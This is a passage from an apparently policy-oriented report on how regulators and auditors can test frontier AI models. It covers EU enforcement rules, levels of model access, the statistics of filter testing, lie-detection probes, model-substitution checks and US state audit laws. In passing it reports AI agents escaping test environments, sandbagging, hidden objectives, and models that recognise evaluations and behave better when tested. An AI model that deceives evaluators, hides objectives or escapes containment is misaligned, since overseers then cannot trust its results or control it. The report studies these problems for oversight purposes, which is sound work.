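Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess those protocols before appointing anyone. CCIA Europe wanted more, including a strict requirement to have such protocols and a duty to delete data when the contract ends. Its concern is reasonable, because an expert with a copy of the model's weights would be an attractive target for thieves.

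A developer can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert lacks the required independence or expertise. The Commission may dismiss the expert on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point, and even then it doesn't have to. The dismissal rule refers to observations under paragraph 4 of the article, but the right to make them is in paragraph 5, which appears to be a drafting error. A court would probably overlook the error, but a developer's lawyers could argue over it.

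### Few people qualify

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a developer or at an organisation that developers invite in. An outside evaluator usually has to sign an agreement with a developer before it sees an unreleased model, if only to keep the results confidential. The Commission must then consider that agreement as a contractual tie. The rule therefore raises doubts about the evaluators with the most recent practice. An academic with no such contracts passes easily but may have worked only with the public interface.

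The same organisations also appear repeatedly. SecureBio (2026), a member of the FAR.AI consortium, had earlier won a contract for biological threat evaluations from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CCIA Europe worried that a single expert might test several competing developers and leak secrets between them. But if the Commission banned experts from testing competing developers, it could soon run out of experts.

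Uuk proposed relaxing the rules now and tightening them later. Until August 2028, the Commission would ignore experts' past ties to developers, so that they could move straight from a developer into testing. After that, it would disqualify experts whose ties to any developer in the previous 12 months created a conflict of interest. Throughout, experts would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job at a developer.

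The Commission did not adopt this plan. Its final rules don't restrict an expert's later employment, so a tester could examine a company's model and join the company soon afterwards. Other EU agencies are stricter, at least about past employment. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, according to Uuk. But medicine has many more experts to choose from.

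Uuk also pointed out that research funding and free computing access can compromise an evaluator even without a contract. METR, for example, accepted free model use from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. The Commission might treat this as shared "resources", but nobody has tested how broadly that term applies.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU. At least half its members plus one have to agree, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, for instance by requesting information or starting an evaluation. It can ask for more information before it decides.

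An alert gives an enforcer short of technical staff the judgement of dozens of specialists, and Article 92 lists it as a reason to investigate systemic risk.

The panel's weakness is that it has no access of its own to developers' internal information. A member working on one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to request documents from a developer, but only if a third of the panel agrees, and the AI Office can refuse. The panel's early alerts will therefore probably depend on published research, system cards and news reports. Such alerts could justify testing a model but would seldom prove a breach by themselves.

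### Acting on a first impression

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the Commission must make a "prima facie" finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. A fine requires stronger evidence, so the Commission could order interim measures based on a few alarming test results while the full evaluation continued.

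CCIA Europe argued that this power is unlawful because an implementing regulation can't give the Commission more power than the AI Act does. In its view, EU law allows such measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products, and not the models inside them. It also complained that developers would have no right to be heard first. The Commission can reply that the AI Act already lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that the regulation only lets it act sooner. Uuk supported the power because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly to the many products built on it.

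The legal objection is serious because the regulation's stated legal basis covers evaluations and fine proceedings but doesn't mention interim measures. If an interim order blocked a product launch, the developer would almost certainly challenge it in court. Until a court decides, the Commission would take a risk by relying on interim measures alone.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments for four weeks. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft, along with an early objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, that "all levels of access granted to employees" would mean something different at every company. BSA's *EU* (2026), a submission from a software industry group, stresses legal certainty and proportionality. CMS's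 *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) highlights the short deadline for answering preliminary findings, in which the Commission tells a developer what it thinks it can prove.

| Issue | March draft | What respondents wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Up to everything employees have | AI & Partners: only what is necessary and proportionate | The same depth, if appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
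| Developer's logs of the test | Commission may have them disabled and removed | CCIA Europe: drop the power | Commission may have them disabled |
| Objections to an expert | No formal right | CCIA Europe: a right to object | Developer may submit reasoned observations |
| Expert's past ties | Contracts in the previous 12 months | Uuk: a wider range of ties, with public declarations | Contracts over at least 12 months, plus a declaration of interest |
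| Interim measures | Only before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: remove them; Uuk: allow them later too | Unchanged |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |

The Commission made concessions on procedure but kept nearly all of its power over the model. It also left out Uuk's proposal that it publish summaries of its evaluations, so outsiders may never learn what a test found unless the Commission imposes a fine.

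### No known use so far

The AI Office has so far relied on written questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release.

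In November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the first steps are always requests for information.

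The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This is the best evidence that the Commission has not yet ordered access to a model, though it can do so before opening formal proceedings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, which urges the Commission to move on to evaluations and build the capacity to check developers' claims.

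The Commission might not be able to test the unreleased research model that mattered most in the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act has exemptions for research, though Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Even if the Commission won that argument, somebody would have to restore the deactivated model before it could be tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, would be much easier to test.

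### Access by consent

Before its powers took effect, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, as American enforcers still do. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer.

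SB 53 doesn't give California a right to test a model. The attorney general can subpoena records, but a subpoena probably couldn't make a developer run a model for the state. In a lawsuit, California's rules of civil procedure let each side demand to inspect, test or sample the other's electronically stored information, and the state could argue that this includes a model's weights. OpenAI would resist such a demand in the pending case, and few judges have had to consider one.

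Government testers in Britain and the United States also depend on developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but no statute obliges a developer to give it access. When The Decoder's article appeared, the institute was the only public authority that had tested Mythos directly. CAISI, under its earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. These bodies often see a model earlier than an enforcer could, but the developer can limit what they see. Developers can also limit what private evaluators see. Uuk notes that METR described its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

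In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator working inside a company could notice a disabled filter in the week it was disabled, which no later test can do. But an enforcer appears to have no legal or contractual say over who these evaluators are or what they may examine. SB 53 doesn't oblige the companies to admit anyone unless they write these promises into their safety frameworks.

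### Passing results to an enforcer

When a developer consents to testing, its agreement with the tester mainly determines whether the tester may share the results. The two governments don't appear to have published the full text of their agreements. US federal employees can commit a crime by disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and a state court generally can't enforce a subpoena against a federal agency. California therefore couldn't count on getting CAISI's files. It could more easily subpoena a private evaluator, because a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse anyone from answering a subpoena.

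Testers also have a practical reason to refuse. If the UK institute handed its findings to a foreign prosecutor, developers might not invite it to test their next models, and governments would then lose their earliest warning of new dangers.

An enforcer would usually do better to ask the developer for its copy. OpenAI quoted results from both the UK institute and CAISI in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, so it must have received at least summaries. The risk summaries that developers publish under SB 53 could also help the attorney general identify whose reports to request.

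## What testing can prove at each level of access

Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with making biological weapons. A tester with an ordinary customer account sends 300 such requests, and nine get through. The observed failure rate is 3%, three times the 1% that the claim allows.

The result could be bad luck, so the tester next works out which true failure rates fit it. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%, which excludes the claimed 1%. If the true rate were 1%, only about one in 280 tests of this size would produce nine or more failures. This figure is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on the other evidence. But the result puts the claim in serious doubt, and in a civil case the state only has to show that the claim is more likely false than true.

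If none of the 300 requests got through, the true failure rate could still be close to 1%, because a filter that misses 1% of requests passes such a test about 5% of the time. The result is therefore barely enough to support a claim that the filter stops 99% of requests, and a claim of 99.9% would need about 3,000 requests without a failure. Small excesses over the claimed failure rate are also hard to detect. If the filter missed 2% of requests, a test of 300 would show that the 99% claim was false only about a quarter of the time, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,200 requests.

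### A fair sample of what?

The arithmetic works only if the 300 requests are a fair sample of the class the developer described. If a tester writes 300 cleverly disguised requests, the test measures how well the filter stops experts, and the developer can answer that its figure covered ordinary users. If the tester instead writes ten questions and rephrases each one 30 times, all nine failures may come from a single question, and the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300.

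The best way to avoid this argument is to ask the developer how it arrived at 99%, then use its definition of the class and its rule for what counts as a failure. An enforcer with access to traffic logs could instead test a random sample of customers' requests. In either case, the enforcer should have a person check the failures. If the tester's grading software wrongly marks one harmless answer in 100 as harmful, even a perfect filter will appear to fail about three times in 300 tests.

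A filter that stops 99% of requests can stop far fewer than 99% of the people who try to get past it. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who sends 100 different requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An enforcer could therefore argue that the 99% claim was accurate but misleading.

The tester still doesn't know whether the filter or the model's own training stopped the other 291 requests. To test the filter separately, the tester needs more than a customer account.

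### Four kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case against relying on black-box access, which lets auditors only send inputs and read outputs. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly worked this way until then. Casper and colleagues argued that a model has too many possible inputs to be understood this way, and that the choice of inputs can bias the result. They also pointed out that an auditor with black-box access can't study filters separately from the rest of the system. Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, when it told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code.

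The first two columns below follow their categories. The other two apply them to an enforcer's questions.

| Access | What the tester gets | What a test can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | How often the whole system gives a harmful answer | Which part of the system stopped a request |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each word | Finer differences between two models | What the model could do after more training |
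| White-box | Weights and internal computations, and the ability to retrain the model | Some abilities and objectives that ordinary questions don't reveal | Which model and filters customers were using |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | What the developer tested, and how | Whether the records are complete and accurate |

An enforcer that lacks a secure place to keep a model's weights might choose what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any analysis on the model but not copy it. Only the European Commission has an express power to demand such access.

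Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box testing the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works however the developer built it. It also carries less risk than deeper access. They added that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this seems too strong, because it holds only if the system treats a tester like any other customer.

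### When more questions can replace access

Companies resist giving testers access to a model's internals, but they already sell millions of its answers. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much a tester could make up for limited access by asking more questions or using more computing power.

Researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the audited model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level it received the numerical score behind the answer, and after that the hidden layers, which are the intermediate computations between input and output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

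The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

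A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs, and more of them make the averages more precise. The 99% filter claim is also about an average. An enforcer testing it for the system as a whole should ask for permission to send thousands of requests before fighting for access to the weights.

### Answers to a different question

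The second task was to catch a developer who secretly answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and chose the substitute inputs so that the false answer came with about the same confidence as the true one.

The probe's score is how often it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Given only the model's yes-or-no answer, the probe scored about 0.50, even at its largest size and with 1,400 queries per model. The numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With all of these, the average was still only about 0.69, though it includes runs with very few queries.

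More queries couldn't replace access here because "yes" is a plausible answer to almost any input, so it doesn't reveal which input produced it. To detect the switch from answers alone, the probe would have had to learn how the audited model works. The first hidden layer is closest to the input and probably keeps traces of it that later layers lose. Once the probe had access to more than the answer, extra queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

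The result also depends on how well the developer cheats. In a simpler version, the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite answer and didn't match the confidence. Those substitutes had scores close to zero, and a probe with access to the scores caught them almost perfectly. So a modest increase in access may be enough to catch a careless developer.

### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four real language models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters, or weights). Each model had answered questions about whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the answer, but not the instructions, and had to identify the lies.

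The table shows its average score across the four models, using the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of the words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer with 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers. Deeper access beyond that first layer added very little. This matters in negotiations because a developer might agree to reveal one layer but refuse to hand over the whole model. The amount of access needed also differed between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, the reply text alone scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. A regulator that based its access rules on Gemma would have required too little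 access to Mistral.

The high scores didn't carry over to other types of lie. When the researchers tried the same probes on models that lied without being told to, or that lied about themselves, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type, where a model chose a different answer to a question from a user with harmful intent, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to 0.5. More training data made the probes slightly worse on new types of lie on average, and more access sometimes made them worse too. The researchers think the probes had learned details of the lies in their training set.

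A flag from even a good lie detector would be weak evidence that a particular answer is a lie. Suppose the detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, and one answer in 100 is a lie. In 10,000 answers it would flag 95 lies and 495 honest answers, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. An investigator could use the flags to choose which transcripts to read first, but shouldn't ask a court to treat a flag as proof.

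### From tiny classifiers to frontier models

Each classifier in the first two tasks takes five numbers as input and has 865 parameters, calculated from the reported layer sizes, while the smallest of the four language models has 24 billion. More queries help with the fairness gap for a mathematical reason that should apply to a model of any size, but the specific gains from each layer probably won't carry over to much larger models.

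The chance-level result for manipulation may be too pessimistic for language models. A 500-word reply has a style, a level of detail and mistakes that could reveal its origin, while a yes-or-no answer contains almost no information. But the probe was trained on about 1,000 classifiers whose false answers were already known, and no enforcer will have 1,000 frontier models with labelled examples of cheating.

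The study's scores are minimums because, as the study acknowledges, a better method could get more out of the same resources. Even the language-model experiment covers only one audit task, with benchmark data. An enforcer can reasonably cite the study when arguing about what access a test needs, but it would be a mistake to cite 0.98 as the accuracy of lie detection.

### A hidden objective

In a 2025 experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues challenged teams of human auditors to find a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team limited to the programming interface did not.

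This is good evidence that a hidden objective can go undetected in ordinary questioning, but a contest between a few teams can't show which resource made the difference. It could have been the training data. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how auditors can search that data for the origins of suspicious behaviour without examining the model's internals. It also covers methods that rely on conversation alone and methods that use weights or internal computations, and describes combining them as a largely unsolved problem.

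*AuditBench* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that access to a model's weights is always decisive. The researchers trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and not to confess to them. They then gave an AI agent different tools for finding these behaviours. Tools that helped the agent question the model worked better than any tool for examining its internals. Tools for examining internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another.

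The two results are compatible. The successful team in 2025 had training data as well as weights, and human researchers may use internal tools better than an AI agent does. But an enforcer with limited legal leverage should probably ask for training data and high query limits first, unless it already has experts who can analyze the weights.

### Failure doesn't prove inability

Even a sound measurement can fail to prove the fact an enforcer needs to establish. The tester may not have drawn out the model's full ability, the model may have behaved differently because it detected the test, or customers may have been using a different version from the one tested.

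Eliciting a model's full ability depends partly on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures, and one who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance. An attacker using a stolen credit card could make thousands of attempts in a weekend.

Black-box access also limits which methods testers can use. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, among the techniques it doesn't allow. They argue that fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that would otherwise stay dormant.

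If a fine-tuned model does succeed, the developer can answer that no customer ever used that version. This is a good answer if the developer claimed only that the product on sale was safe. It is much weaker if customers can fine-tune the model themselves, or if the developer claimed that the model lacks the ability altogether.

A success also needs checking, because a trained biologist who corrects the model at every step may have done the hard part. The tester should record the full exchange and have someone with less knowledge repeat it. It would also help to have people with similar knowledge try the task without the model.

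An enforcer whose tests all fail can still argue, as the FTC did against Workado, that the developer lacked the evidence for its claim.

### Models that recognise a test

Goyal and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A test question may be recognisable because it is unusually tidy or describes a company that doesn't exist. If a model behaves better when it detects such signs, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour with customers. It may also break a rule in a test that it would follow in real work.

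The developer alone can cause the same problem. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. In either case, the natural remedy is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour under ordinary conditions. A case involving a carmaker showed regulators how much that comparison can reveal.

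### Volkswagen on the road

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars. The engineers put portable equipment in the cars and drove them on public roads, whereas regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory.

They had little money. The team proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) describes a team of five, three of them graduate students at the time, who alternated 16-hour shifts to drive the cars around southern California and up to Seattle. The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. One of them covered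 nearly 4,000 kilometres, as the ICCT notes in *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

The team also tested two of the cars in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), where they performed "just as we would imagine", team member Dan Carder told Claims Journal (2015). But on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW met the emissions targets, so the standard was evidently achievable.

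Volkswagen had installed software in nearly half a million American cars to recognise laboratory tests. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and it turned on the full emissions controls only during a test.

Official checks missed Volkswagen's defeat device software. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, that carmakers had to test vehicles after production and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its own laboratory. Neither programme indicated a problem. The EU relied more on government testing before sale, which didn't uncover the software either.

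### From a discrepancy to an admission

The road tests proved that the cars polluted far more than they should, but didn't show why. After the team published its report in May 2014, Volkswagen told regulators that the cause was a software problem and that a voluntary recall would fix it. The recall late that year made little difference. Volkswagen admitted the real cause in September 2015, after the EPA and CARB demanded an explanation and refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

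Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the former students, wrote in slides that serendipity "played a major role" and that CARB "carried the torch". An outside team found the discrepancy with about $70,000, but getting the explanation took a regulator with power over sales. An American attorney general has less leverage over an AI developer, because the state AI laws don't require approval before a model goes on sale. The attorney general could still use a similar discrepancy in a model's behavior to justify a subpoena for the code that sorts requests.

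An investigator could cheaply run the equivalent of a road test by opening an ordinary paid account, sending the kind of requests customers send, and comparing the answers with those from a test the developer knew about. A large difference between the two sets of answers would need an explanation.

The comparison is harder to make with AI than with cars. Volkswagen had to meet a numerical emissions limit, but many AI safeguards have no such limit. A developer may also block a test account that sends hundreds of requests about weapons, as a good safeguard should. Some differences in results also have innocent explanations, for instance that the official tester used a version without filters.

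### Was it the same model?

The students could be confident they were driving the same cars CARB had tested. Someone who uses a model over the internet can't be sure which model they are using, and the developer can change it between requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines the case where a provider secretly uses a different model from the one it advertises. The provider might use a compressed copy to save money, or send only some requests to the substitute.

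The simplest check is to ask the model what it is, but a developer can instruct it to give any name. Statistical methods are better. In model equality testing, a tester sends the same questions to two systems many times and checks whether the answers could plausibly come from the same source. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that earlier researchers applied this method to companies hosting Meta's Llama models and found that a third of the services they audited deviated from the published weights.

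*One Token Is Enough* proposes a cheaper method that uses answers only one token (a word fragment) long. Models asked for a random number choose some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The tester needs only the text of the answers, so the method works with an ordinary account.

These methods can catch a substitution more easily than they can rule one out. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and flagged one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from the official ones. But its researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the samples it used. A flag isn't conclusive either, because with the 5% false-alarm threshold they used, an enforcer who ran 20 comparisons between identical models should expect about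 one to look different by chance.

A determined provider can also recognise common test questions and use the right model only for those. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a study that found software-only methods unreliable at detecting subtle substitutions. It adds that a provider's ordinary operations can mean a service no longer matches the model someone tested, even when the provider thinks the model is the same. Detecting a change therefore doesn't prove that the provider deceived anyone.

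### Proving which version customers used

Most of these methods need a trustworthy reference copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but only the developer has the weights of a closed frontier model. An enforcer could partly make up for this by saving several thousand answers from each major model on the day of its release and asking the same questions again every month. That would detect many changes but wouldn't show what the developer changed or why.

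Stronger methods need the developer's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret material and use it to check a model's identity from the reasoning summaries shown to users. Another option is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. Either method would have to be in place before a dispute, so neither can help with a model the developer has already withdrawn.

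A developer can also change a system without changing the model's weights, by altering a filter, the standing instructions or the tools the model can reach. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) write that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid. They describe four levels of assurance and reserve the highest for audits that can rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

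To prove past conduct, an enforcer will usually need records that connect the test to the product. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. If the developer computed a hash of the model's weights at release, the enforcer can compare it with the hash of the file it receives. A match shows that the tester has the released weights, but only the deployment logs and filter settings can show that customers were using them.

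## Independent audits paid for by the developer

Requiring developers to hire auditors shifts much of the technical work from the enforcer to the auditor, at the developer's expense. An auditor who visits every year can also often read deployment logs and filter settings that the developer might delete before an enforcer asks for them. In the hypothetical case of the missing filter, the auditor would compare the framework with the configuration records and report that the filter was off for 19 days. An attorney general could start a case from that report without employing an engineer.

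The enforcer still has to decide how far to trust the report. It needs to know whether the auditor was competent to notice a missing filter, whether the audit covered the programming interface, and whether the auditor was free to report what it found. A lawyer can check the auditor's staff and contracts, but the methods are harder to judge, and the report's conclusion alone doesn't show how likely the audit was to find a breach. Suppose the auditor checked the filter's settings on 12 random days of the year. The chance of missing a 19-day gap would be slightly over half, so a clean report would mean very little. With 60 random days, that chance would fall to about 3%.

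### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit (the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

From 2028, the Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses the auditor and doesn't need the state's approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the audit's result.

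Failing to get an independent audit is a breach, so hiring an unqualified or compromised auditor could also be one. But the state would have to prove that the auditor was unqualified or compromised, and the law doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but it may not cover a separate consulting contract or free use of the developer's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI. The law also sets no waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor.

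Under the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, the audit covers only the section that requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish risk summaries and avoid false statements, although Skadden describes it as covering the law's obligations in general. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in another section. An auditor might still discover an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor must check whether the developer followed it.

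The audit covers compliance with the ban on false statements, so the auditor must examine the evidence for the developer's safety claims before it can responsibly confirm compliance. The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, but doesn't specify whether that includes running the model.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with an explanation and the rationale for each. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, and list the people involved. The rationale may be especially useful to an enforcer because it could record the developer's excuse before any lawsuit begins. But a clean report doesn't rule out a breach, because a developer can substantially comply and still break a promise in its framework,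 which is enough for a penalty.

### What the attorney general receives

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency agency. The law gives the attorney general access only to a redacted version, even if they ask for more. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

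The attorney general would probably need a subpoena to get the full report. The legislature seems to have expected this, because it exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

The auditor's working papers may contain little evidence, because a developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. The state could end up with a signed conclusion but no copy of the configuration record behind it. If the developer allowed it, the auditor could reduce this problem by listing the hash of each file it relied on. An enforcer could then subpoena those files and use the hashes to check that they hadn't changed.

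The Illinois law has no special rule on whether the state can use an auditor's findings as evidence, so the ordinary rules apply. It also has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

### Voluntary audits in California

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the assessed company pay its auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors, and these procedures must take account of matters such as conflicts of interest and misrepresentations in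 audit reports. An enforcer without specialists could use the state's list of recognised auditors as a first check on an auditor's competence.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration proves little about competence. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure, but doesn't take an exam.

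The independence rules in AB 1405 are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not audit its own work. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer on what is being audited, and nobody may seek a job with the developer while auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the legislature removed that rule. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead.

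AB 1405 also requires the auditor to list any matters within the audit's scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. NASA's study of Toyota would have been easier to interpret with such a list. The auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years, so an enforcer could subpoena them. Illinois has no such rule for auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
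|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, from registered auditors |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the framework, publication and honesty duties, and internal controls | Risks of an AI system or model, or controls needed to comply with state law | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Who receives the report | The developer; the public and the state get a redacted copy | No rule for individual audits; the state receives a yearly report on the auditor's methods | The developer |
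| Use in enforcement | No special rule on findings; a missing audit is a breach | In a lawsuit over harm, the fact of an audit is relevant but not conclusive | No special rule on findings; the state can remove an auditor and refer it to the attorney general |

### A federal bill and a White House accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of frontier AI. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require independent audits of large frontier developers, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. Its requirements depend on a developer's size, and it covers companies based on their spending on AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan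 bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

The bill grew out of a broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft has a section on audits by "independent verification organizations", the same term California uses. Congress had not passed the bill by late November, so the rules on who chooses the auditor and who sees the full report could still change.

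A federal audit could replace the Illinois one, because the Illinois law lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law that the state emergency agency has designated as equivalent. One condition is that the federal law requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment. The state's own audit section doesn't mention incident reporting, so the legislature may have thought its audits covered more than they do.

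Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed to use outside auditors in an accord they signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so an enforcer can't penalise a company merely for ignoring it. A company that falsely told its customers it had hired an auditor could still face a deception claim under consumer law.

### How much a reader can rely on an audit

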